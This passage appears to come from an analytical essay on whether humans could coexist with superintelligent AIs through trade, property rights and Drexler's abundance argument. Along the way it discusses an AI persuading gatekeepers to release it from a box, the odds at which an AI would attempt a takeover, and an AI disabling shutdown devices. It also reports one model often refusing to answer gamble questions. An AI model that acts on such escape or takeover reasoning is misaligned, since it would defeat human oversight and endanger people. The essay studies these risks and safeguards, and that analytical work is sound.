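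Some people hand over decisions without anyone trying to persuade them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma et al., 2026) used AI to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for those that risked distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions. Fewer than one in a thousand were severe cases, though the rate was higher when people discussed relationships and other personal matters. Some users asked the chatbot to write emotionally important messages for them and apparently sent the text unchanged.

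Users also rated these risky conversations higher than ordinary ones, so a company that trained its AI on user ratings could encourage this dependence without intending to. The study measured the potential for harm rather than harm itself, and many people would defend their right to take a machine's advice.

### What short experiments cannot show

Yudkowsky ran a more direct test in the early 2000s. He played an AI locked in a box, and another person played a gatekeeper who would win money by keeping it there. By his account, he persuaded the gatekeeper to let him out in three of five games. He kept the conversations secret, so nobody can check how he did it, and five games with a human playing the AI are very weak evidence about machines. Still, they suggest that a gatekeeper's promise to keep refusing is less reliable than it sounds.

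The larger experiments tested an easier kind of persuasion than this, because participants lost nothing by changing a survey answer and very little by giving up part of a £1 bonus. Someone who controls access to a power station has more to lose, has probably had some training and can ring a colleague. People in that position might resist a superintelligence much better than participants in a paid survey resisted a chatbot.

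The experiments report averages, but an attacker may need only one success. Suppose an AI has a 1% chance of persuading each of 500 keyholders, any one of whom can open the system. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%. Nobody in these experiments spent years with the same AI, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would make the effects last or add up.

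We can't safely extrapolate from today's systems to a superintelligence either. In the 2026 study, the AI moved people about 4 points further when it made roughly three times as many claims. If that pattern continued, another tripling would bring it to about 111 claims and gain about 4 more points, but few people would read that many. So a superintelligence would need better methods, not just more text. We can't learn from experiments on current models whether human minds have weaknesses that such methods could exploit.

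### Mistaken trades without deception

The second objection would apply even if every AI were completely honest. A LessWrong commenter on the AI chapter argued that trades with a superintelligence need not be Pareto improvements in the ordinary sense, because humans "make systematic mistakes". The commenter added that anyone who could tell which trades are good for humans would already have solved the key parts of the alignment problem that the proposal was meant to avoid.

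DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006) give a modest example in *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*. The American health club members they studied had chosen a monthly contract costing more than $70 and went about 4.3 times a month. They paid over $17 a visit when a pass would have cost them $10 a visit. The clubs didn't hide the prices. Most likely the members expected to go more often than they did.

A gym offers everyone the same few contracts and profits from customers who overestimate how often they will go. A superintelligent seller could learn what each customer tends to overestimate and design a contract around it, while describing every term truthfully. Each customer would sign willingly, believing it was a good deal.

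Calling such a deal a mistake requires a standard for what is good for people. If whatever they agree to counts as good for them, mistakes are impossible by definition and premise 3 is trivially true. If the standard is what they would choose with more knowledge and clearer thinking, someone has to work out what that is. Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that a superintelligence should take roughly this standard, applied to all of humanity, as its goal. If the standard is a list of things that are good for everyone, it requires an agreement on values that is unattainable under premise 1.

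Supporters can reply that societies already correct some mistakes without a theory of the good life. European law gives people of every political and religious view 14 days to cancel most online purchases. But laws like this mostly address mistakes that legislators have already seen, and a superintelligence could find new ones.

The book's suggestion for better deals has the same weakness. Both sides of a contract would rate terms such as the price, the payment date and the right to cancel, and software would look for a combination that neither side could improve without hurting the other. If Ruth overestimates how often she'll use something, her ratings will contain that error.

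I think this objection does more damage to the claim that voluntary deals benefit people than to the claim that people can coexist with AIs. Someone who keeps overpaying for gyms still has a home and can refuse the next contract. The danger comes from trades people can't recover from, such as selling all their land or voting to put an AI permanently in charge of the electricity grid.

### Making a bad yes less costly

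Ruth can limit the damage from any one bad decision by granting a little access at a time and using references that she can revoke. However, revoking access doesn't bring back money she has already sent, and agreeing to a small request can make her more likely to agree to a larger one. In 1966, the psychologists Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked Californian homeowners to put a large, ugly road-safety sign in their front gardens. About 17% of those who had received no earlier request agreed, compared with 76% of those who had already agreed to display a tiny sign on the same subject. Later studies have usually found much smaller effects. Even so, Ruth should look at the total she has granted as well as at each new request.

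Delays should help, because persuasion fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on a new donation decision had disappeared after about four and a half months, though the charity kept the original donations. Nobody measured how much the effects fade in the first few days, the length of delay people would put up with.

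A week's delay is safer if the grant takes effect only when Ruth confirms it at the end, provided the service can't talk to her during the week. Doing nothing then protects her. If the grant instead takes effect automatically unless she cancels it, she has to change her mind and then act to stop it.

Requiring several people to approve a grant helps less than it might seem. Suppose an AI has a 48% chance of persuading each approver, the share of people who changed sides in the experiments. If three people decide independently and all must agree, the AI's chance of getting the grant falls to 0.48³, or about 11%. If only two of the three must agree, its chance is still 47%. If the AI has a 90% chance of persuading each approver, the two-out-of-three rule raises its chance of getting the grant to about 97%.

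Requiring unanimous approval offers less protection if the AI can keep trying. With ten independent attempts, each with an 11% chance of success, it would succeed at least once about 69% of the time. The approvers also may not be independent of each other, since an argument that convinces one engineer will often convince another with the same training. It would help to choose people with different backgrounds, keep them from discussing the request with the AI together, and limit how often it can ask.

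Clear permission screens address understanding more directly, though people often ignore permission requests and warnings. *Android Permissions* (Felt et al., 2012) found that only 17% of people paid attention to permissions when installing an app. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) examined about 25 million browser warnings. People ignored 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections but only 33% of Firefox's, so design may make a large difference. A good screen for Ruth would appear rarely and tell her what new things the service could do with her email. Merely labelling the request as AI-written would probably not help, since Hackenburg and colleagues note that such labels have not been found to make messages less persuasive.

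Capability security offers another defence, because the service also needs access to talk to Ruth. Her system could give it a channel that carries only fifty words every minute and a half, or only answers to questions she has asked. The experiments suggest that such a limit would reduce a current AI's persuasiveness to about that of a champion debater. That is still very persuasive, and a superintelligence might need far fewer words. The limit would also make the service less useful for anything that requires a long explanation.

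### An adviser on the human's side

The book describes AI assistants that would know their owners' goals, find partners for them and negotiate on their behalf. It suggests that strengthening humans may be a better long-term strategy than weakening AIs. Such an assistant could check all 37 of the service's claims before Ruth finished reading the first, and tell her which were false and what the service had left out. This would help with the weakness that the experiments found.

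But Ruth then has to decide whether to trust the adviser. If it is much less capable than the service, the service may fool it. If it is equally capable, it is another superhuman persuader, and she talks to it every day. She could hire a second adviser to check the first, but she would have no better way to check the second.

The regress stops if engineers can build one adviser that reliably acts in her interests. Doing so would solve the alignment problem for at least one very capable system. To warn her about mistaken trades, the adviser would also need some idea of what is good for her. Serving one person's values may be easier than serving everyone's, since nobody has to settle disagreements between people, but it is still the kind of problem the proposal was meant to avoid.

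Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies could give one side an advantage in persuasion by choosing which positions their models will argue for. If most people rented their advisers from the same two or three companies, those companies could influence millions of decisions, even though each user had their own adviser.

One possible safeguard is to make advisers argue against each other. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed this in *AI safety via debate*, hoping it would be harder to defend a lie than to expose one. Khan and colleagues (2024) tested the idea in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Two AIs argued for different answers to a question about a story that the human judge couldn't read. Judges chose the correct answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate.

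This encouraging result shows that a person can sometimes judge between experts who know more than she does. But each question had a known answer, and the debaters could support their claims with quotations that a program checked against the story. No such text exists for checking claims about what the service will do with Ruth's email over the next five years. The debaters must also be real opponents, because two AIs that expected to gain from the same outcome could agree to take turns losing.

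A more limited adviser would do only work that people can check. It could compare a claim with its source, add up the access Ruth has already granted and list the worst things the new reference would allow. Engineers could test such a program, and perhaps prove parts of it correct, without first specifying what makes a good life. Ruth would know much better what access she was granting, but she would still have to judge whether the trade was worth it.

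## Whether a superintelligence gains from trading with humans

Supporters rely on comparative advantage for the trade half of premise 4, the claim that AIs gain more from dealing with humans than from attacking or displacing them. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still gains by employing him, because she can't operate during the hours she spends typing.

### A worked case

Suppose that in an hour an AI can make 1,000 units of A or 500 of B, while a human can make one unit of A or two of B. The AI is far better at making both, but it gives up two units of A for each B it makes, while the human gives up only half a unit. Both therefore gain if the human trades B to the AI at any rate between half a unit and two units of A per B.

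At a price of one A per B, she spends the hour making two B and sells them for two A. Working alone, she would have made one A, so trade doubles her income. The AI pays two A for goods that would have cost it four A to make, so it saves two A, or 0.2% of its hourly output.

Both sides gain, as the theorem implies, but the AI gains only 0.2% of an hour, or about seven seconds. If explaining the job and checking the work takes longer than that, the AI does better to make the two units of B itself.

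The theorem also doesn't determine the price. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* notes that two parties can both benefit from trade without the principle settling how much each gets. At 0.6 A per B, the human earns 1.2 A for an hour's work. If her food and rent cost 1.5 A, she can't live on her wages even though she has gained from trade. The AI would never pay her more than 4 A for that hour, because it can make the same goods itself for 4 A.

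Now suppose that the land and energy that sustain her would yield the AI five A an hour. If the AI displaces her, it gains five A and loses the two A it saves by trading with her, a net gain of three A an hour. She can't change this by working for less, because even at the lowest price she would accept, the AI saves only three A, which is less than five.

The result changes if the AI can't take her land. It then has to rent the land or leave her alone, and she could charge nearly five A an hour, more than it would ever pay for her work. A tenant is worse off because her landlord can accept the AI's five A, which she can't match from any wage the AI would offer.

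Progress in AI makes the problem worse. If the AI becomes ten times as productive at both goods, it still gives up two A to make each B, so her two B still save it two A. But the same land might now yield it 50 A.

Some economists are more hopeful. Noah Smith accepts that AI may become better than people at every task, but thinks most people could still have well-paid jobs. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* quotes this passage and disputes it. Smith's hope is reasonable while computing power is scarce. Econlib gives the example of a radiologist who handles the cases that need a lot of context, because the computing power needed for them could be used to read thousands of routine scans instead. But if the computing that replaces her comes to cost less than the lowest wage she could live on, a hospital has no financial reason to employ her.

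### What the theorem assumes

Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, works through a similar case with two countries that make hot dogs and buns. Trade cuts the stronger country's working time from 26 hours to 25 and the weaker country's from 50 to 45. He accepts the arithmetic but objects that it depends on the assumption that everyone's labour continues to exist.

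Being able to do useful work doesn't guarantee that the work will cover the cost of staying alive. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. Horses could still pull carts, but for most of them the work was no longer worth the cost of their feed.

He applies the same reasoning to sunlight. Earth receives about 0.000000045% of the Sun's light, the same proportion as $77 out of $170 billion. An AI that was collecting all the light would give up very little by leaving a gap for Earth. But you can only sell a billionaire a biscuit for $77 if he values it that highly and can't buy one for less elsewhere. An AI that cared about people might give them the light for nothing, but then its values would be protecting them rather than trade.

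The LessWrong discussion *Comparative advantage and AI* points out that the theorem assumes each party can choose to be left alone, and that it shows trade is at least as good as that. The theorem doesn't compare trade with killing the other party and taking everything. Critch raised the same difficulty about bargaining.

The fur trade between Europeans and Native Americans lasted for more than two centuries, so one contributor was right to object to the common claim that they hardly traded. But a long record of profitable trade didn't protect the Cherokee and other nations once others wanted their land more than the trade. In the 1830s the American government drove them out because settlers wanted the land for cotton.

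### Ants and orangutans

People who doubt that AIs will trade with us often say that we don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023), who studies the future of AI, replies that ants would be well worth hiring. They could clean the insides of pipes, chase pests off crops and look for leaks behind walls. She roughly estimates that a colony of a million ants eats about $3 worth of sugar a day and could keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean for $5. We couldn't get these services by force, because dead ants can't work. We don't hire ants because we can't tell them what we want or get them to keep a bargain. AIs can talk to people, so this obstacle won't apply.

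Her argument defeats the analogy, but she accepts that it doesn't settle whether a superintelligence would trade with humans. Ants can do many things that humans can't, while humans may eventually have no skills that an AI lacks, so she wonders whether AIs will want to trade with ants for longer than with humans.

She also suggests a simple bargain in which the ants leave the house and we don't kill them. Even unskilled humans could offer an AI a similar deal by getting out of its way. Both sides would be better off than if they fought, but that was also true of the deal Ben accepted when Ana could wreck his market stall.

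The LessWrong reader who raised the problem of mistaken trades preferred to compare humans with orangutans. The reader argued that voluntary exchange has been great for people but that orangutans gained nothing from it, even though they are good at things that humans are not. Researchers estimate that Borneo lost more than 100,000 orangutans between 1999 and 2015. Hunters killed many of them. To get timber and palm oil, loggers and plantation companies cleared the forest where others lived, though the companies had nothing against orangutans.

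The book's AI chapter offers three replies. The first is that humans may be worth having around because they are different. Two forms of life that evolved separately may both gain by combining what they have, and people already find their lives richer because animals are so unlike them. That may be true, but many people love orangutans and donate money to save them, and the orangutans' forest has still shrunk. An AI that valued human variety might also be content with a few thousand humans, or with good records of them.

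Humans may also change, and the chapter asks whether "we" will by then be ordinary people, people with AI assistants, or some mixture of human and machine. The reader replied that the best chess player in the world is not a human working with a computer. In 2005, two amateurs with ordinary computers won a tournament open to any combination of people and machines, but a human partner adds little or nothing to today's best programs. To keep up, enhanced people would have to improve as fast as AIs do. And if an implant did all of someone's valuable thinking, customers would be paying for the implant, so her income would depend on whether she owned it.

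The chapter's best reply is that animals never had enforced boundaries. If orangutans had owned the forest and been able to keep loggers out, the palm oil companies would have had to pay them or go elsewhere. This answers the objection, but it makes premise 4 depend on premise 2. The AI trades because it can't take what it wants, so the expected gains from trade can't also be the reason it leaves the boundary alone.

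### How humans could lose with every boundary intact

Even secure boundaries might not be enough. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could permanently lose their influence over the world without any AI attacking them or plotting to seize power.

One argument starts from the observation that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, partly because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These systems also need people to function, which is easy to overlook because every society so far has needed them. Someone can buy coffee near her office because farmers, shippers and baristas want her money, and she has money because her work is useful. About 60% of American national income goes to labour. If AIs did the work instead, most of that money would go elsewhere, and businesses would have less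 reason to provide what she wants.

This can happen without anyone intending it. A firm that waits for a human to approve each decision loses customers to a firm that doesn't. Students stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which leaves employers with fewer skilled people and more reason to automate. In Kulveit and colleagues' simplified model, wages rise at first, then collapse before machines have taken over every task. Wages in such an economy might peak just before the collapse, so rising wages would be a poor sign that workers were safe.

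Governments would change too. They currently need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. States funded by oil depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. A state that taxed AI companies and used AI police might be even less responsive. It could pay everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that this would only move the problem, because people would then depend for everything on a state that no longer needed them.

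Disempowerment can be *relative*, where people stay prosperous but control a shrinking share of the economy, or *absolute*, where people struggle to meet basic needs. Suppose humans and AIs each start with half of all income. If human income grows by 2% a year and AI income by 20%, then after 30 years humans earn 1.8 times as much as before, but their share has fallen from 50% to less than 1%. A change like this could pass the proposal's test of being Pareto-preferred, as long as people care only about what they can buy and not about how much say they have.

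Relative loss can turn into absolute loss when people need something in fixed supply. A group with less than 1% of all income can't bid much for land, so rents could easily rise by more than 2% a year. Suppliers might also stop making some goods for humans because other customers pay better.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks this story leaves out politics. He says Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes things worse but ignore feedback that would slow the process, so in their account society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People act on what they expect to happen. A rumour that a bank will fail can cause a run on it, and an expectation that AI will take over could likewise cause strikes, bans or serious conflict long before AI is capable of taking over.

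Jedlička's criticism is fair about the early stages, though Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate. They answer that companies growing rich from AI would use their money to influence politicians and public opinion. Timing probably matters most, because a general strike loses its force as employers stop needing workers. If Jedlička is right that people will react early, they will do so while employers still need their labor.

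### Living from property after wages fall

People without wages could live on what they own. Capital, which includes machines, buildings and company shares, has historically earned 20% to 40% of income in developed countries. In their December 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that capital's share would approach 100% once machines could do all the work. Until now, extra machines have been less and less useful because there were only so many people to operate them. Trammell and Patel explain that robots that need no operators would remove that limit.

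Many people own very little, however. According to Trammell and Patel, about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42% held no shares in 2022. The poorer half of the country holds about half its wealth in real estate, usually a home. An ordinary house does not help make chips or robots. The price of a typical American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, so most of the house's value comes from an ageing building and from being near other people. Even if courts protected every owner's property perfectly, many people would have almost nothing to live on.

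Economists and bloggers have argued about how AI would affect the distribution of wealth among owners. One view, summarised in Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, is that everyone would have equally good AI investment advisers and earn the same return, so today's distribution would persist. Trammell and Patel expect the gap to widen, because the rich tend to save more and can invest in private firms that are closed to small investors. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, observes that the argument combines several questions, including how easily machines replace workers and how fast equipment wears out.

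A more basic dispute is whether humans would own the capital at all. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz lists assumptions that Trammell and Patel leave unstated, including that humans remain the main owners and that everyone respects their claims indefinitely. He quotes Yudkowsky, who compares relying on human property law in a world of superintelligences to showing the sea a note that says you own it.

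In episode 48 of the podcast AXRP (2026), Guive Assadi argues instead for giving AIs property rights, because an AI that owned things would be reluctant to do anything that made property in general less secure, including robbing humans. *Consider granting AIs freedom* similarly proposes that AIs could own themselves and sign contracts.

This gives AIs a motive they would otherwise lack, but Mowshowitz doubts it would protect humans for long. He expects AIs to end up with most of the capital, and thinks they might then agree to take what humans own while respecting one another's claims. People have done this, as when Henry VIII seized the land of England's monasteries in the 1530s and sold much of it to gentlemen, who kept it securely for generations. Assadi's argument works better if human and AI property are so mixed up, for example as shares in the same companies, that nobody can attack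 one without damaging the other.

Humans might also lose their capital legally. Beren Millidge's *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* compares future humans to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled the government, yet within two centuries they had become a minor force, in many countries without violence. Millidge thinks this happened partly because the new wealth came from factories and railways rather than farmland. Investors today can't easily buy a share of everything either, because much of the growth is in start-ups closed to outside investors.

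Some value would also go to the AIs. A medieval landlord could set the rent to take nearly all of the surplus because he knew roughly what a field could produce. The owner of a data centre can't know what an AI tenant will earn there, so the tenant will sometimes keep a profit and invest it.

Small leaks can have large effects. Suppose humans start with all the capital, which earns 10% a year, and 1% of what they own leaks to AIs annually. If neither side spends anything, AIs own as much as humans after about 76 years. If humans also spend 5% of their capital each year on living expenses, and AIs still spend nothing, AIs catch up in about 35 years.

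Readers of Millidge's essay gave two good replies. The first was that the heirs of European nobles are still rich on average, so losing control of society didn't ruin those families. Another reader answered that most of the old landowning class has vanished. The second reply was that aristocrats had to rely on managers with interests of their own, whereas humans could keep most of their capital if their AIs were loyal to them and as capable as any others. That would work, but only if engineers had already solved the alignment problem.

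Public policy could give capital to people who have none. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) ranks the options by how much control they give citizens. A basic income gives them money but little control over the machines that produce it. A state investment fund gives them a bit more control, through their government. Universal basic capital gives each person their own shares, possibly with limits on selling them, much as Inheritance Day would with the resources of space.

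It is uncertain whether payments to people who can't earn would last. Trammell and Ho point out that rich countries already support the elderly and the disabled, and that this support need not stop. But today's pensioners can vote, and they have working children who expect pensions themselves. A reader of Patel's *Give AIs a stake in the future* could think of few or no groups that lost all their economic power but kept their political power.

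Trammell and Ho describe an extreme option for people who want a stronger guarantee, in which each citizen owns some valuable equipment and has a device that can shut it down or destroy it. This would give people without jobs something like the power to strike. The device closely resembles the switch that let Ruth cut off her calendar service and has similar weaknesses. An AI that runs the equipment has a reason to disable the device or buy it from its owner. The owner also has to be willing to use the device when the equipment might be producing her own food and electricity.

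## Abundance as a reason to share: Drexler's Paretotopian argument

Trading with humans may save an AI too little to give it a reason to spare them. Drexler argues that abundance gives another reason to share. If resources are about to grow enormously, every party can become very rich on a modest share, and fighting for a bigger one puts those riches at risk. He made this argument in a 2018 talk and an August 2024 essay, both called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. If it applies to AIs, it supports premise 4 even when humans have nothing to sell.

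### Two parties and a growing total

A and B each hold half a unit of resources. If the total can't grow, A can gain only what B loses. Drexler lets the total grow and measures the results with *logarithmic utility*, which gives every doubling of wealth the same value, so going from $100,000 to $200,000 counts as much as going from $100 million to $200 million.

When a party's holdings change from 0.5 to x, its utility changes by ln(x / 0.5), where ln is the natural logarithm. If the total grows by 50%, an equal split gives each party 0.75 units and raises its utility by ln 1.5, or about 0.41. If A takes 90% instead, A gets 1.35 units and its utility rises by about 0.99, while B falls to 0.15 units and its utility drops by about 1.20. Drexler shows these outcomes as curves on a graph, and the table lists their values.

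| Growth of the total | Equal split, each party | A takes 90%: A | A takes 90%: B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +0.41 | +0.99 | −1.20 |
| Thousandfold | +6.91 | +7.50 | +5.30 |

With 50% growth, a greedy A leaves B much poorer than before, but with thousandfold growth, B ends up 200 times as rich even if A takes 90%. Drexler's Paretotopia is the region of the graph where every party gains a great deal. In the talk, Drexler imagined billionaires building starships while the world's poorest people had only orbital spacecraft, and said he was serious.

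Under this formula, abundance raises the value of the fair share, which A could lose by fighting. It doesn't make greed less rewarding, since taking 90% rather than half adds ln 1.8 = 0.59 to A's utility in both rows.

### How much risk deters a grab

Drexler says that "greed brings risk" but doesn't calculate how much risk would deter a grab. We can calculate this from his model if we assume that a failed grab leaves A with its original half unit. Let F be A's gain from an equal split, G its gain from a successful grab and p the chance that the grab fails. Grabbing has the higher expected gain only if (1 − p) × G is greater than F, which means p must be below 1 − F/G. That threshold is about 59% with 50% growth and about 8% with thousandfold growth.

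This result supports Drexler's argument, because a one in ten chance of failure would be enough to deter A. But it depends heavily on diminishing returns. If A's utility were linear, so that each extra unit was worth as much as the last, the thousandfold threshold would be about 44%.

It also depends on A losing a lot if its grab fails. If A lost nine-tenths of its original holdings as well, the threshold would fall only from 8% to 6%. A milder loss would change it much more. If A still received 10% of the larger total after a failed grab, the threshold would rise to 27%, and if everyone went back to an equal split, A would lose nothing by trying.

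Abundance gives A more to lose from a fight, but it also makes B less willing to start one, so A could demand 90% in the hope that B will give in. If B accepts 10% of the thousandfold total, it gains 5.30. If it fights, it could win an equal share worth 6.91, or lose and stay where it started, so it should fight only if its chance of winning is above 5.30/6.91, or about 77%. With 50% growth, B should fight at any odds, because accepting 10% would leave it worse off than losing. People often refuse unfair offers even when they lose something by it, which helps Drexler's case, but A would have to believe that B would do the same.

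### One decision or many

The essay says the parties must in effect face a single decision covering the whole expansion. Drexler gives 3.5% a year as the typical rate of global growth. At that rate, the economy takes about 12 years to grow by half and about 200 to grow a thousandfold, which is further ahead than almost any government plans.

Seventeen rounds of 50% growth would multiply the total by nearly 1,000. But if A looked only one round ahead, it would apply the 59% threshold each time and might be willing to grab in every round. The argument therefore works best if the expansion is fast. Ajeya Cotra, who studies the future of AI, argues that a civilisation of superhuman AIs might develop molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that travel near the speed of light within a year or two. In response to claims like this, Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) calls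 for more thought about the physical work involved, such as surrounding a star with solar collectors. If building takes many decades, leaders have more time to fight over each small gain.

They must also expect the expansion before it happens. A government that expects 3% growth will bargain as if that is all there is to share, even if the technology could produce much more.

Drexler points out another weakness in a footnote. Most people with $100,000 a year would be far keener to double it than to turn a windfall of $100 million into $200 million, although logarithmic utility treats the two as equal. This supports his argument at first, because a bigger share of a vast fortune looks even less important to people at today's incomes. But it also means that people's preferences depend on how much they already have. Once they are used to $100 million, doubling it may seem worth a fight again,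 so a deal that everyone liked beforehand might need enforcing afterwards.

### Status and power

Some people care about having more than others, and abundance can't give everyone the top position. A party with 90% of the total has nine times as much as its rival whether the total has grown by half or a thousandfold. If we added ln(A's holdings / B's holdings) to A's utility to represent A also caring about this ratio, the threshold for thousandfold growth would rise from 8% to 29%.

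Drexler replies that great wealth can soften this conflict, because the rich can keep their lead while everyone else lives very well. That seems right about people who want to be richer than others, but it doesn't help with people who want power over others, a desire the essay calls "problematic". Growth also can't produce more of a contested holy place such as Jerusalem. His May 2025 essay *Coercive Cooperation* admits that a model based on material welfare may undervalue the joys of crushing an enemy or reclaiming sacred soil.

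### Whether AIs are parties at all

Drexler's parties are mainly states and people. In another 2018 talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, he said he would focus more on human decision makers using AI than on AI systems acting for themselves. One of his examples is a superintelligent translator that understands history, chemistry and human motives but has no goal beyond translating text.

*Framework for a Hypercapable World* develops this into the claim that intelligence is "a resource, not an entity". Evolution favoured organisms that preserved themselves, whereas developers select AI systems for how well they do tasks. Drexler accepts that a system pursuing an unlimited goal would probably seek resources and resist shutdown. But he thinks engineers can get superintelligent work done through limited tasks with fixed budgets, in which case only the humans would need a reason to share.

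The Foresight proposal needs more than that, because it allows for AIs that answer to no one. Drexler's idea of diminishing returns comes from human life, where a tenth house adds less than the first. Some human wants are also *satiable*, meaning that a person who has enough wants no more. But an AI that wants paperclips might value the trillionth as much as the first.

### Offers to an AI that always wants more

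Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) calculates how much humans would have to offer such an AI for its cooperation. Suppose the AI has a 50% chance of taking over the universe and would get nothing if it failed. If its utility is linear in resources, humans have to offer it more than half the universe. Abundance doesn't help, because what the AI would gain by taking over grows as fast as what humans can offer.

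Logarithmic utility may not be enough either, because it has no upper limit. An AI with this utility might have to choose between cooperating, which multiplies its resources by 100, and attempting a takeover, which has a 10% chance of success and leaves its resources unchanged if it fails. It will attempt the takeover if success would multiply its resources by more than 10²⁰. For an AI that starts with one data centre and hopes to win billions of galaxies, the gain could easily be larger than that. Drexler's result was much more favourable to cooperation because his parties were choosing between half of everything and 90% of it, but humans might not want to offer an AI half.

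Forethought therefore recommends training AIs to have *bounded* utility, meaning utility with a ceiling. Its main example is u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w), where w is the AI's wealth in dollars. This AI always prefers more money, but its utility can't exceed 1, so a 50% chance of gaining the universe has an expected utility of at most 0.5. If the AI thinks there is a 51% chance that humans will keep a promise to pay it x dollars for cooperating, the offer has an expected utility of 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)), which exceeds 0.5 once x reaches about $394. If the payment is spread over time and the AI discounts future money by 10% a year, this comes to about 10 cents a day.

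An AI like this would be *risk-averse*, since it would choose a smaller, more likely reward over a gamble with a much higher average payoff. It would have a reason to share, but only while it thought humans were more likely to pay than it was to win. Forethought accepts that an extremely powerful AI might be almost certain of winning. If it had a 99% chance of winning, humans would have to convince it that they were more than 99% likely to pay. The plan is more promising for earlier, weaker AIs, which humans could pay to reveal their real goals or to help make later systems safe.

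Risk aversion can also create a new danger, because a risk-averse AI will go to great lengths to avoid the worst outcomes. Forethought gives the example of one that cares only about human welfare and might try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a tiny risk of something worse. Similarly, an AI that wanted only to keep one small object safe could always use more military force to guard it. Satiable wants therefore don't guarantee modest behaviour. Forethought suggests combining risk aversion with respect for laws and instructions, which means giving the AI more of the values that the Foresight proposal was meant to do without.

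A reader in the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs* made a similar objection, asking why engineers who could make a superintelligence want paperclips in a risk-averse way couldn't stop it wanting to fill the universe with them. Forethought answers that risk aversion leaves much more room for error than good values do. If an AI's risk-aversion coefficient were 0.000001 instead of 0.01, or 10,000 times smaller, it would accept about $3.94 million instead of $394, and a superintelligence's work could easily be worth that. This is a good reason to think risk aversion may be easier to instil, but engineers would still have to shape what the AI wants.

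### How current models treat gambles

For *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues offered language models a choice between a sure number of tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. They varied the sure amount to find where each model was indifferent. GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at 7.57 tokens, well below the average payout of 10. GPT-5.1 valued it at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49, which the researchers count as risk-neutral.

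They found that newer models generally, and increasingly, just calculate the average payout and choose the higher one across several kinds of gamble, often whatever the prize is. Claude Opus 5 was an exception, being more risk-averse and more sensitive to context, and Claude Opus 5.5 was so cautious that it often refused to choose.

This is discouraging for anyone who expects AIs to develop diminishing returns to resources on their own. But a model that maximises imaginary tokens may behave differently with real resources, and Mikaelson and colleagues warn that answers about lotteries may not predict how AI agents act. The gambles also had even odds, so they are weak evidence of how a model would treat a small chance of an enormous prize.

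Training can change these attitudes, at least in smaller models. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) reports that models with 9 billion to 31 billion parameters learned risk aversion that carried over to situations unlike those in training. It leaves open whether the models' preferences are coherent enough for anyone to secure their cooperation by offering something in return. Forethought says that in its early experiments, risk aversion learned with small stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomical ones. Those stakes were hypothetical, and nobody can safely test a model by giving it a real chance to take over the world.

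### Defence instead of an arms race

Drexler returns to states in later work. *Coercive Cooperation* describes a hypothetical case in which two great powers can each use AI to seek either secure defences or domination. The table lists power A's payoff first.

| | B seeks defence | B seeks domination |
|---|---|---|
| A seeks defence | +95, +95 | −100, +100 |
| A seeks domination | +100, −100 | Perhaps +100 or −100 for either |

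The abundance argument implies that the gap between 95 and 100 is small. In an arms race, both states risk everything for those five extra points, and neither can know who would win. Drexler says that both would choose defence if they had good information and confidence in each other.

The argument depends heavily on mutual confidence. Taken literally, the payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by seeking domination whatever the other does. If B seeks defence, A can get 100 instead of 95 by seeking domination. If B seeks domination, A has some chance of winning if it does the same and is sure to lose if it doesn't. Abundance makes the gain from dominating a defensive rival small but doesn't remove it, and it doesn't reduce the fear of attack.

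Drexler's solution is defensive stability, with AI designing the defences. Fairly modest defences would change the calculation. Against a peaceful rival, a bid for domination is worse than staying peaceful if it has more than a 2.5% chance of ending in a payoff of −100. Against a hostile rival, suppose a defended state keeps its 95 if its defences hold and gets −100 if they fail. Defence is then better than an evenly matched race once it works just over 51% of the time. These figures depend on Drexler's illustrative payoffs, and a state that valued victory at 200 would be much harder to deter.

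If state A sees the benefits before state B does, it can put pressure on B, which Drexler calls coercive cooperation. He prefers *warnings* to *threats*, a distinction he takes from the economist Thomas Schelling. "If you attack us, we'll defend ourselves" is a warning, because the speaker would do it anyway. A threat is harder to believe, because the promised punishment might also hurt the speaker. A could warn B that an arms race may destroy them both. Drexler adds that if B understands the alternative and still refuses it, A can reasonably suspect hostile intent and strengthen its forces. But B may well think that A's "defensive" system is a trick, and take the build-up as proof.

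### Preparing policies in advance

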